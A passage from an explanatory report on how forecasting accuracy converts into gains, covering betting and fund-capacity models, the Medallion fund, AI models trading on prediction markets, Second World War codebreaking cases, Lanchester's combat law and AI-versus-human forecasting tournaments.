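| 60% | $112 | $10.10 |
| 70% | $264 | $41.74 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $200 |
| 100% | As much as possible | Nearly $500 |

Each extra percentage point is still worth more than the last. Profit per bit is about $347 at the lower hit rates and rises towards $500 for a perfect forecaster. The limited pool therefore stops winnings from compounding, but it doesn't produce diminishing returns to accuracy, whether accuracy is measured in percentage points or bits. Over 10,000 races with new money from the public each time, the 55% forecaster would make about $25,000, and even a perfect one could not make more than $5 million.

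#### The capacity of a fund

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) applies a similar limit to investment funds. In its model, a skilled manager can find undervalued shares, but the cost of doing so rises faster than the size of the fund, because large trades push prices against the manager and there is less research behind each dollar. The fund should grow until the cost of investing one more dollar equals the extra return the manager can earn on it.

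Suppose actively managing $1 billion costs $10 million a year, and costs rise with the square of the amount managed. A manager who can beat the benchmark by 2% before costs should then manage $1 billion, for a gain of $10 million after costs. One who can beat it by 4% should manage $2 billion, for a gain of $40 million (own calculations). A manager with twice the skill, measured in extra return before costs, therefore earns four times as much. But neither manager would gain anything by putting the profits back into the same strategy, because the fund is already at its most profitable size.

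These gains go to the managers rather than to investors. Investors move money into any fund they expect to beat the benchmark until the fund's size and fees have used up the expected advantage. In the example, the first manager could charge a 1% fee and the second 2%, and investors in both funds would expect to earn no more than the benchmark. Investors' returns are thus a poor measure of forecasting ability, and Berk and Green conclude that a fund's failure to keep outperforming does not mean that its earlier success was luck.

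In the working-paper version, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on money flows between funds and fund survival rates, and found the data consistent with 80% of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. That figure depends on the model being right. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in fund size caused by investment returns, and offers a different model of how investors judge managers.

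#### Prices that reveal the forecast

Trading also reveals what the trader knows. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which anyone can pay a cost c to learn something about the future return on a risky asset. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price. Uninformed traders can't see the news, but they know that a high price often means it is good. They can't be sure, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

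As more traders pay for information about an asset, its price reflects more of that information and each informed trader gains less. No more traders buy the information once the gain only just covers its cost. If the price reflected everything, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, and the price would then have no information to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore argue that prices must remain partly wrong when information is costly.

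What happens when the forecasts get better depends on who can buy them. When some traders but not all buy the information, the model has the condition

uncertainty given the price ÷ uncertainty given the information = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty is the variance of the return and a is the traders' aversion to risk. The quality of the information doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the information improves and its cost stays the same, prices become more revealing by just enough to keep an informed trader's lead, measured in bits, where it was (own calculation from their formula). Better forecasting that everyone can buy makes markets more accurate without making its users any richer relative to other traders.

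A firm with a method that nobody else can buy is in a better position because rivals can't enter and compete the advantage away. They can still learn from its trades, so the firm has good reason to trade quietly and in small amounts.

### The Medallion fund

The best-known example of such a method is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, using figures from a 2019 book by Gregory Zuckerman, reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. After very high fees, it compounded at 35% to 40% a year, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), enough to turn $10,000 into about $100 million over 29 years.

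Such returns don't require very accurate forecasts. A bettor who followed Kelly's rule and won 51% of about 2,500 independent even-money bets a year would increase their capital by 66% a year (own calculation). Medallion's hit rate can't be worked out from its returns, because a few good forecasts and many slightly useful ones could produce the same result. Borrowing and low trading costs can also raise returns.

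Medallion can profitably invest only a limited amount, which sharply limits its gains. One million dollars growing at 66% a year for 31 years would become about $6.7 trillion (own calculation), but Medallion has never held more than $10 billion, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*. It trades on short-term price signals, where mispricing is greatest but a fund can invest less before its own trades remove the opportunity. Renaissance's funds for outsiders trade over longer periods and have had less impressive returns.

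Quant Enthusiasts (2026), an investment newsletter and a weaker source than the others, reports that Medallion closed to outside money around 2005 and that the firm pays out profits each year to keep the fund near $10 billion. If so, Renaissance judged that more money would not earn the same return. A $10 billion fund that returned 66% a year before fees would make $6.6 billion. If it paid out that profit each year, its owners would become very rich, but the yearly profit would stay about the same instead of growing exponentially like the wealth of Kelly's gambler.

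The firm's history also shows how a forecast can fail to produce a profit. The Economist reports that the firm's share-trading team struggled for months until a programmer found that one line of code, out of half a million, used a fixed value for the S&P 500 share index instead of the current one.

### AI forecasters that trade

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models can make money from their forecasts on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of about 60%.

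*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored 23 models and model variants on 1,367 events from Kalshi, an American exchange. About three-quarters of the events were sports. Each model received the same news and current market prices, and a simulated trader staked $1 on whichever side of each contract the model's forecast favoured. The table shows some of the results, where a return of $1.00 means breaking even.

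| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | $0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | $0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | $0.88 |

No model broke even on average, although Yang and colleagues describe the returns as "promising". Better Brier scores didn't reliably bring better returns. Across all the forecasters, including the market price, the correlation between ranking by Brier score and ranking by return was only 0.17 (own calculation). Some of this mismatch is noise, since the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's return was 9 cents either way. GPT-5's Brier score was also too close to the market's to establish that GPT-5 was the better forecaster.

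The trading rule was crude because it placed a bet even when the model's forecast was close to the market's. A trader who bet only when the gap was large might have done better. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but the market's forecasts reflected late news sooner and became more accurate than the models' as the result approached.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every model lost money, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. The average loss on Polymarket, another exchange, was 1.1%, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because trading on Polymarket began four weeks later and the models could search all its markets, whereas Kalshi's list was fixed. Models that did more research did no better. The trial lasted only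 eight weeks, and later models may not repeat these losses.

Statistical forecasters have also struggled to beat prediction markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested models based on opinion polls against Kalshi's prices for US elections and found that none would have made a profit in the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million. One model clearly beat the market in races for individual House districts. But those contracts were only six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts, so the model could have made little money from them.

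Some mispricing persists in larger markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. In the presidential contests, a trader who believed Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi's would have made 73 cents per dollar nationally and 49 cents in the battleground states. But results in different states tend to move together, so these gains come from far fewer independent bets than contracts. The same strategy lost money in the races for governor.

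### Why better scores can earn less

A trader's profit depends on which side of the price the forecast falls, but the Brier score doesn't depend on the price. Yang and colleagues give an example with an event that has a 60% chance of happening and a contract that costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But the first bets against the event and loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while the second bets on it and gains an average of 10 cents.

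The second forecaster profits only because the stake is fixed. Under Kelly's rule, someone who puts the chance at 90% stakes 80% of their capital at even odds. If the true chance is 60%, they would lose a quarter of their capital per bet in the long run, while the first forecaster would lose about 2.5% (own calculations). The score in bits predicts both losses, since each forecast leaves more uncertainty than the market price. The measure of accuracy that matches profit therefore depends on how the trader sets the stakes.

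Copying the market price is another reason for the gap, since a forecaster who does this gets the market's Brier score but has no edge over the market. The models in Yang and colleagues' test could see the prices, so some of their accuracy may have come from those prices.

A small improvement in the Brier score can still represent a valuable edge. Suppose the true chance is π, the price is m and the forecast is f. Then

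expected Brier advantage over the market = (m − π)² − (f − π)²

If the estimate of π is perfect, only the first term remains. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the possible advantage over a heavily traded market is 0.01 to 0.03, and calls it intrinsically small. Yet an advantage of 0.01 requires prices to have a root-mean-square error of at least 10 cents (own calculation). On a 50-cent contract, a 10-cent error gives an expected return of 20% before fees.

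Trading fees make the smallest forecasting advantages unprofitable first. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. At that price, a trader who is right 51% of the time loses an average of 0.75 cents per contract and would need to be right more than 51.75% of the time to profit. A trader who is right 55% of the time makes an average of 3.25 cents, but the fee cuts the maximum growth rate of their money from 0.0072 to 0.0031 doublings per bet (own calculations). The fee is a quarter as large for orders that wait for another trader to accept them, so the 51% forecaster could make a small profit if other traders accepted enough of these orders.

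### Survivorship

Medallion is famous because it succeeded, and funds with similar forecasts may have failed without anyone writing about them. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each place 10,000 bets with a 51% hit rate, staking 2% of their capital each time. About 160 would lose money, the typical gambler would end with 7.4 times their starting capital, and the luckiest ten would end with more than 770 times their starting capital (own calculations). Anyone who studied only those ten would overestimate what a gambler with 51% accuracy typically earns by a factor of about 100. Gamblers with the same hit rate who staked too much would mostly have gone broke and been left out of the record.

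Luck alone does not explain Medallion's returns well. If each year were a coin toss, the chance of 31 winning years in a row would be about one in two billion. Even if an ordinary fund had a 75% chance of a gain each year, only about one in 7,500 would gain 31 years in a row (own calculations), and that would not explain the size of Medallion's gains. Institutional Investor quotes finance professor Cornell, who had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it".

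Medallion is good evidence that a trading operation can sustain an exceptional edge for decades. It can't show how often equally good forecasts produce such profits. Measuring that would require the records of every fund that tried, including those that closed. The AI trials avoid this problem by publishing the losses of all entrants, but none has lasted long enough to show whether a small edge would compound.

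## Case histories of wartime intelligence

In war, as in a market, acting on good information can reveal it. An enemy that suspects a leak can change its codes, and one that keeps losing ships can send more aircraft to protect them. The best-documented cases come from the Second World War, when the British and Americans read many of their enemies' coded radio messages. "Ultra" was the British name for what they learned from the most important ciphers, especially those of the German Enigma machine. These forecasts were not given Brier scores, so historians can judge their accuracy only by which details of a plan the codebreakers got right, what share of messages they could read, and how many hours they took to read them.

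### Crete, May 1941

The German attack on Crete was the first mainly airborne invasion in history, and the British had read the plan two weeks earlier. On 6 May, according to *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016), they sent a decrypt to General Freyberg, who commanded the island's defence. It listed the German targets (Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo), the aircraft that would move there, and the supplies and anti-aircraft units that would follow by sea. *The Battle for Crete* (2021) describes a decrypt of 12 May showing that the Germans had postponed the invasion from 17 to 20 May to wait for a tanker of aviation fuel. NZHistory, a New Zealand government site, lists the date among the few things the British did not know, but also says Ultra kept Freyberg informed of the delays. The paratroops landed on 20 May in the three areas he and his commanders had predicted, as the Australian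 War Memorial's *Crete, Kreta* notes.

Freyberg had about 35,000 troops. According to Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, the defenders far outnumbered the attackers and had more heavy weapons, though they had almost no air cover. The Germans had badly underestimated the size of the garrison.

The British misread how the attackers would arrive. The decrypts mentioned mountain troops without making clear how they would travel, and according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Freyberg's staff concluded that a whole mountain division would come by sea. The Germans planned to fly the division in. British intelligence chiefs in London also expected an attack split evenly between air and sea, and Freyberg placed his troops accordingly.

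The forecast was right about the place and the date, but this mistake mattered because the best defence depended on how most of the attackers would arrive. If they were coming by sea, it was worth guarding the beaches at the expense of the airfields, but if they were coming by air, the defenders could win by holding three airfields, because transport aircraft need somewhere to land. The defenders pulled back from the airfield at Maleme during the first night, German aircraft began landing mountain troops there the next day, and the British evacuated the island by the end of the month.

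*Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* concludes that decrypts could change outcomes only where commanders and troops were strong and competent enough. Richter's figures suggest that the defenders had enough men, so poor use of those men and a lack of aircraft better explain the failure. But Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, argues that the warning made the German success a Pyrrhic victory. The forecast therefore looks more valuable if the payoff is German losses rather than possession of the island.

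### Midway, June 1942

A year later, the US Pacific Fleet won a battle using a less complete forecast. Its codebreakers at Station HYPO in Pearl Harbor had cracked only part of the Japanese navy's main code, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. From the beginning of May, they and a sister station in Melbourne could see that Japan was preparing to attack Alaska and Midway, a small American island base.

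The Japanese messages called the main target "AF". Melbourne and Washington both linked the letters to Midway, but a U.S. Navy history reports that Washington took them for a communications label, not a place. To settle the matter, the codebreakers arranged for Midway to report by uncoded radio message that its fresh-water equipment had broken down. A Japanese message soon followed saying that AF was short of water. The analysts then correctly predicted an attack on 4 June.

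The prediction also had to reach someone who would act on it. Joseph Rochefort, who ran Station HYPO, was supposed to send his findings to Washington, which would combine them with other reports and pass the result to commanders. The historical article *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (Station HYPO, 2025) describes how he instead went directly to the intelligence officer for the fleet's commander, Admiral Nimitz. If Rochefort had followed the rules, Nimitz might have received Washington's interpretation first.

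Nimitz had very few carriers to place. Two, under Admiral Halsey, were in the South Pacific to protect Port Moresby, in New Guinea. Decrypts showed that Japan had given up its planned landing there, so Nimitz could bring them back. A third, the *Yorktown*, needed months of repairs, but dockyard crews patched it up in time for the battle. According to The Washington Times (2012), Nimitz also considered sending the carriers out of danger. A wrong guess about Japan's target could have been disastrous because he seemed to have only "one shot at the enemy", as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Battle Midway* puts it.

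The codebreakers put three American carriers in position to surprise four Japanese ones at Midway, but they could not determine the outcome of the fighting. American dive-bombers wrecked three of the Japanese carriers within about five minutes, and the historian Raymond Carr thinks the battle "could have gone either way". If the aircraft had arrived a few minutes earlier or later, Nimitz might have lost his fleet despite having an excellent forecast. One battle can't show how often the same information would have led to victory.

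### The Atlantic convoys

German submarines, or U-boats, attacked Allied merchant ships throughout the war and regularly reported their positions by radio. British codebreakers could read these messages in some periods but not in others, so the campaign offers a rough natural experiment.

British codebreakers began reading the naval Enigma regularly around June 1941, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer convoys around the waiting U-boats. Hinsley reports that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, and an average of 120,000 tons a month between July and December. He cites an estimate that the decrypts saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in monthly losses accounts for just under a million tons (own calculation), and the rest depends on an allowance for the growing number of U-boats at sea. Germany also moved 21 U-boats to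 the Mediterranean in those months, but Hinsley counts this as an indirect result of Ultra, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there.

In February 1942, the Germans changed their Enigma system, and the codebreakers lost access until December. Convoy losses in the second half of 1942 were three times those of the same period in 1941, according to the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command. But the United States had entered the war in the meantime, more U-boats were at sea, and for months they had easy targets among unescorted ships along the American coast.

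The codebreakers regained access in December 1942, and losses fell until the end of February. Some of the worst convoy battles of the war followed. Michael Gannon, in *Battle of Atlantic, Black May*, counts 72 ships sunk in the first twenty days of March 1943, and Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, points out that the British were often reading Enigma during these battles. There were now too many U-boats for convoys to avoid them all. Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, a US Navy study, gives these figures for the North Atlantic.

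| Month in 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

The reversal between March and May owed little to any improvement in codebreaking. Hinsley attributes it to long-range aircraft, better radar, equipment for locating radio transmitters, and groups of warships with their own aircraft carriers. He thinks Ultra made all of these much more effective, but that the offensive would have been impossible without them.

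#### Faster and slower days

Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, avoids many of these problems by making finer comparisons. The Germans changed some of their Enigma settings every day but others only on odd dates, so the keys for even dates were easier to break. Codebreakers broke them about 8 hours faster, when the average break took about 30 hours. U-boats hit 23% fewer ships on even dates.

This comes closer to measuring marginal value than anything at Crete or Midway, because it compares faster intelligence with slower intelligence, in hours of delay. But it is not conclusive. The gap between odd and even dates was about as large in number of ships when the Allies couldn't read the messages at all. Oehlen discounts that gap because it was only 6% of the much higher losses in those periods and chance could easily explain it.

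Oehlen also digitised 43,272 decrypts from December 1942 to the end of the war and followed individual U-boats after the Allies read their positions. Over the next five days, these U-boats sank about 80% fewer ships than others on patrol. Some may have reported their positions just after an attack, when they would have sunk fewer ships anyway, but leaving out messages that mentioned convoys made little difference. A simulation based on these estimates suggests that the decrypts saved 421 ships, or 40% of those that would otherwise have been lost.

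The same messages did much less to help the Allies sink U-boats, leading to only one extra sinking for every 90 decrypted positions. A convoy can avoid a known position by changing course, but an attacker has to get a ship or aircraft there before the U-boat leaves. Oehlen thinks the Allies also deliberately held back, since a run of well-aimed attacks might have led the Germans to replace Enigma. British orders did forbid operations that might arouse suspicion. Oehlen finds that the effect on U-boats grew later in the war, when secrecy mattered less, but better aircraft and weapons could have produced the same pattern.

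#### The other side's codebreakers

The Germans were reading Allied messages too. Behrens used the U-boat command's war diary to determine that the command had usable decrypts on 39 of 266 convoys between July 1942 and March 1944. U-boats found these convoys at about twice the rate of the others. Behrens estimated that without decrypts the U-boats would have sunk about 199 ships instead of 263.

That estimate is fragile because it assumes that a U-boat without decrypts could effectively search 1,900 square miles a day, the average for the other convoys. The Germans sent their U-boats after the convoys they knew about, which made them less likely to find the rest. In the second half of 1942, when they had decrypts on only 3% of convoys, the average for the others was 2,500 square miles. Using 2,500 throughout would reduce the extra sinkings from 64 to zero, and using 2,000, which Behrens considers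 closer to the truth, would give about 53 (own calculations).

German capacity was limited as well. In May 1943, 40 U-boats, nearly the whole North Atlantic force, chased a single convoy, so any others the Germans knew about could pass safely. After the Allies changed their cipher that June, each U-boat found convoys at about two-thirds of the late-1942 rate but sank ships at less than a fifth of the rate for that earlier period. Worse information can explain part of the drop in convoys found. Sinkings fell much further mainly because U-boats that found a convoy could no longer attack it with much success.

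### Keegan and Hinsley

The military historian John Keegan used several of these cases to argue that intelligence seldom decides battles. Warner, reviewing Keegan's book *Intelligence in War* under the same title, quotes his conclusion that "ultimately, it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". Crete is his best evidence, because the side with the better information lost. The convoy battles of March 1943 and the role of chance at Midway also support him.

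Warner replies that no working historian of intelligence claims otherwise, and that Keegan leaves out the intelligence that governments use to set strategy. Edward Luttwak goes further in his Los Angeles Times review, *A fight between spies and might*, calling Keegan's argument "flat wrong -- or at least greatly exaggerated". He argues that good intelligence about which targets matter lets a small force achieve a great deal.

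Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, argued that Ultra shortened the war but did not win it, since Britain and the Soviet Union had both survived the German offensives of 1940 and 1941 with little or no help from it. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives his estimate of the reduction as at least one year and perhaps two.

Hinsley reasoned that without Ultra, Rommel's army would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying the reconquest of North Africa by at least a year. U-boats would also have sunk many more ships, and the Allies could not have gathered enough men and supplies to invade France in 1944. Before the landings, the Allies had correctly identified and located almost all of the 58 German divisions in the west, and Hinsley thought the invasion would have been impracticable or would have failed without this information.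 He suggested that it might have had to wait until 1946.

Each step is plausible, but each adds uncertainty. Get History's *Tackling the mythology of the Arctic convoys* quotes the historian Clay Blair, who held that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain's Atlantic supply line. Hinsley agreed that they would not have defeated Britain, so the dispute is about how long the shortages would have delayed an invasion. That delay might not have prolonged the war by the same amount. Hinsley asked what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the meantime, and said that not even counterfactual historians could answer.

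The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Keegan asks what decides a battle and Hinsley asks how long the winning side took to win the war. An intelligence advantage can shorten a war by a year and save hundreds of ships without changing who wins.

The Mediterranean supply war shows how much the value of intelligence depended on having the forces to act on it. From the summer of 1941, the British regularly read the Italian cipher for supply shipping, and by November they were sinking up to half of the ships bound for Rommel's army. Germany responded with aircraft and U-boats that neutralised Malta, the British base for these attacks. Hinsley says this "cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts". The British could still read the cipher throughout this period, and after they resupplied Malta in 1942, Axis losses rose again, to 45% of the cargo that sailed in October.

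Both historians argue from selected cases. People remember Crete because the defenders lost despite an excellent forecast, and Midway because a disputed forecast helped the Americans win. Few remember Mareth, a battle in Tunisia in 1943, where Ultra gave full details of the enemy's strength but ordinary reconnaissance had already provided enough. A fair sample would include many such cases, as well as days when decrypts arrived too late to use. Even with complete records of who knew what and when, nobody can observe how the same battle would have gone without the decrypts. The Atlantic campaign allows better estimates because it has thousands of comparable days, but those estimates apply to convoys and not to invasions or single fleet battles.

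### Converting information into numbers

A simple model of combat gives a rough idea of how large an opponent a force could match with better information. In 1914, the engineer Frederick Lanchester suggested that a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units (Kirkpatrick, 2021, *How Important are Superior Numbers?*).

Suppose two forces have A and B units, and each unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate, a for the first force and b for the second. Then A falls at the rate bB, and B falls at the rate aA. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, because the losses on the two sides change its two terms by the same amount. The forces are evenly matched if aA² = bB², which gives

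B/A = √(a/b)

If better information doubles a force's effectiveness, an opponent 41% larger can match it. The table gives other cases (own calculations).

| Gain in effectiveness from information | Size of an opponent that can match it |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times as large |
| 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times |

Returns diminish steeply when an advantage is measured by the size of the opponent it can offset. A force with a tenfold gain would narrowly beat three equal rivals combined, but lose to four.

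The square law increases the value of information, rather than reducing it, when the information lets a commander concentrate scattered forces. At Midway, three American carriers faced four Japanese ones, which gives strengths of 9 and 16, so each American carrier needed to be about 1.8 times as effective as a Japanese one to make the fight even. If Halsey's two carriers had stayed in the south, the *Yorktown* alone would have had a strength of 1. Moving them therefore multiplied American strength by nine (own calculations, which leave out the aircraft based on Midway).

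The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches to a new target when its current one is destroyed. It also assumes that effectiveness stays constant, that nobody retreats and that no reinforcements arrive. If units instead fight in separate duels, strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of units, not by its square, so an opponent needs ten times as many units to match a tenfold gain in effectiveness.

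Real battles give the law little support. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a test by the analyst Willard, who fitted a general version of the equations to historical battles. If either law or a mixture of the two were correct, one exponent should have been between 0 and 1, but his estimates ranged from −0.27 to −0.87. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* found that none of the basic versions fitted those battles particularly well or consistently outperformed the others. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could fit the square law to the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War only by dividing it into three battles, and a model with constant casualties then fitted just as well.

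The conversion also applies only to forces that fight. The Allies gained most from knowing U-boat positions when a convoy changed course and avoided battle, and that gain did not depend on the relative strength of the escorts and the U-boats.

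## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score every entry against the outcomes weeks or months later. Since 2024, AI systems have answered many of the same questions as some of the best human forecasters. By late 2026, the leading systems were about level with the best people on short-term public questions, and neither side had a clear lead in the most careful comparisons.

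### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The rest are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so the models can't have learned them in training.

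The results appear on two boards. The preliminary board ranks entries on dataset questions alone, usually about ten days after submission. The tournament board adds market questions, and new entries appear on it only after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. This is weaker evidence than the tournament ranking, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which machines do well. On the tournament board, the top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

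*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that this compares improving AI systems with human performance from two years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

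#### Beating the price in the prompt

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench also sees a market price from ten days before the deadline. ForecastBench's index gives a perfect forecaster 100 and someone who always says 50% a score of 50. Dominus calculated that an entrant who copied the market price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than copying the price would score. About three-quarters of the entries on the tournament board scored no higher than an entrant who copied the price.

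Dominus also ran a stricter test against the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did significantly better than the price if tested alone, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. Both advantages are within the 0.01 to 0.03 that *Foresight Arena* considered possible against a heavily traded market. The 0.005 difference between them is too small to mean much, given that the two sides answered different questions.

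Half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little for any forecaster to add. A small average advantage may therefore include larger advantages on the questions that were still uncertain.

### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same months. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the early 2026 contest. Metaculus had ten of its top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, forecast 99 questions. It compared them with the ten bots that had the best results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. It combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast and hid the Pros' answers from the bots.

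The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero would be a tie. The summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the outcome, so they convert into bits (own calculation, treating every question as yes-or-no).

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' shortfall in bits per question |
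|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.16 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.13 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.26 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.29 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.018 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.004 |

A gambler who used the Pros' forecasts to bet by Kelly's rule against odds set by the bots would have doubled their money about every 3.5 questions in the second quarter of 2025. With the summer 2026 gap between the Pros and the bots, doubling would take about 270 questions (own calculation). That gap may be due to chance, since neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie.

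Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings use total points, so they penalise bots that skip questions. One bot averaged more points per question in spring than half of the Pros but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The bots did relatively better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

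#### The September cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with hundreds of entrants. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reported in July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, which a bot went on to win. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place on 5 September.

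One cup is weak evidence about who forecasts better. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares cup results to exhibition matches.

The winning entry suggests that an accuracy edge is hard to keep. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that is right, a firm with the best forecaster today has only a short lead over anyone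 who can pay for a chatbot, at least on questions that public information can answer.

#### Cheaper forecasts

So far, AI may have changed the cost of forecasting more than its accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. An organisation that could afford expert forecasts for only a few decisions a year can now get AI forecasts for thousands of decisions. This added breadth increases the total value of forecasting, even if AI systems never become more accurate than people.

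A developer at Preseen used an AI system to turn $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, nearly 16 doublings (own calculation). Astral Codex Ten suggests that speed contributes a lot to such results, since an AI system can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets a week. The developer said he couldn't get the same return on his winnings, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had arrived. His return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns. FutureSearch's own $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September.

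### Ranking technology ventures

The AI lead was much larger in a contest against business people. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money.

The researchers turned each project into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount raised so far. Nineteen language models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons per model. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They also had 346 managers make three of these comparisons each, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on camera, without any technology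 to help them.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The last column shows the money raised by each forecaster's five favourite projects as a share of the money raised by the five projects that raised the most. Five projects picked at random would have raised 19% of that total on average.

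Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors favours the models, because the more entrants a side has, the luckier its best one is likely to be. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor also falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.063). But the average model's correlation, taken from the paper's regression results, was 0.51, which was higher than any person's. In a second sample of 26 projects, with no human participants, the models had slightly lower correlations and the same ones tended to do well.

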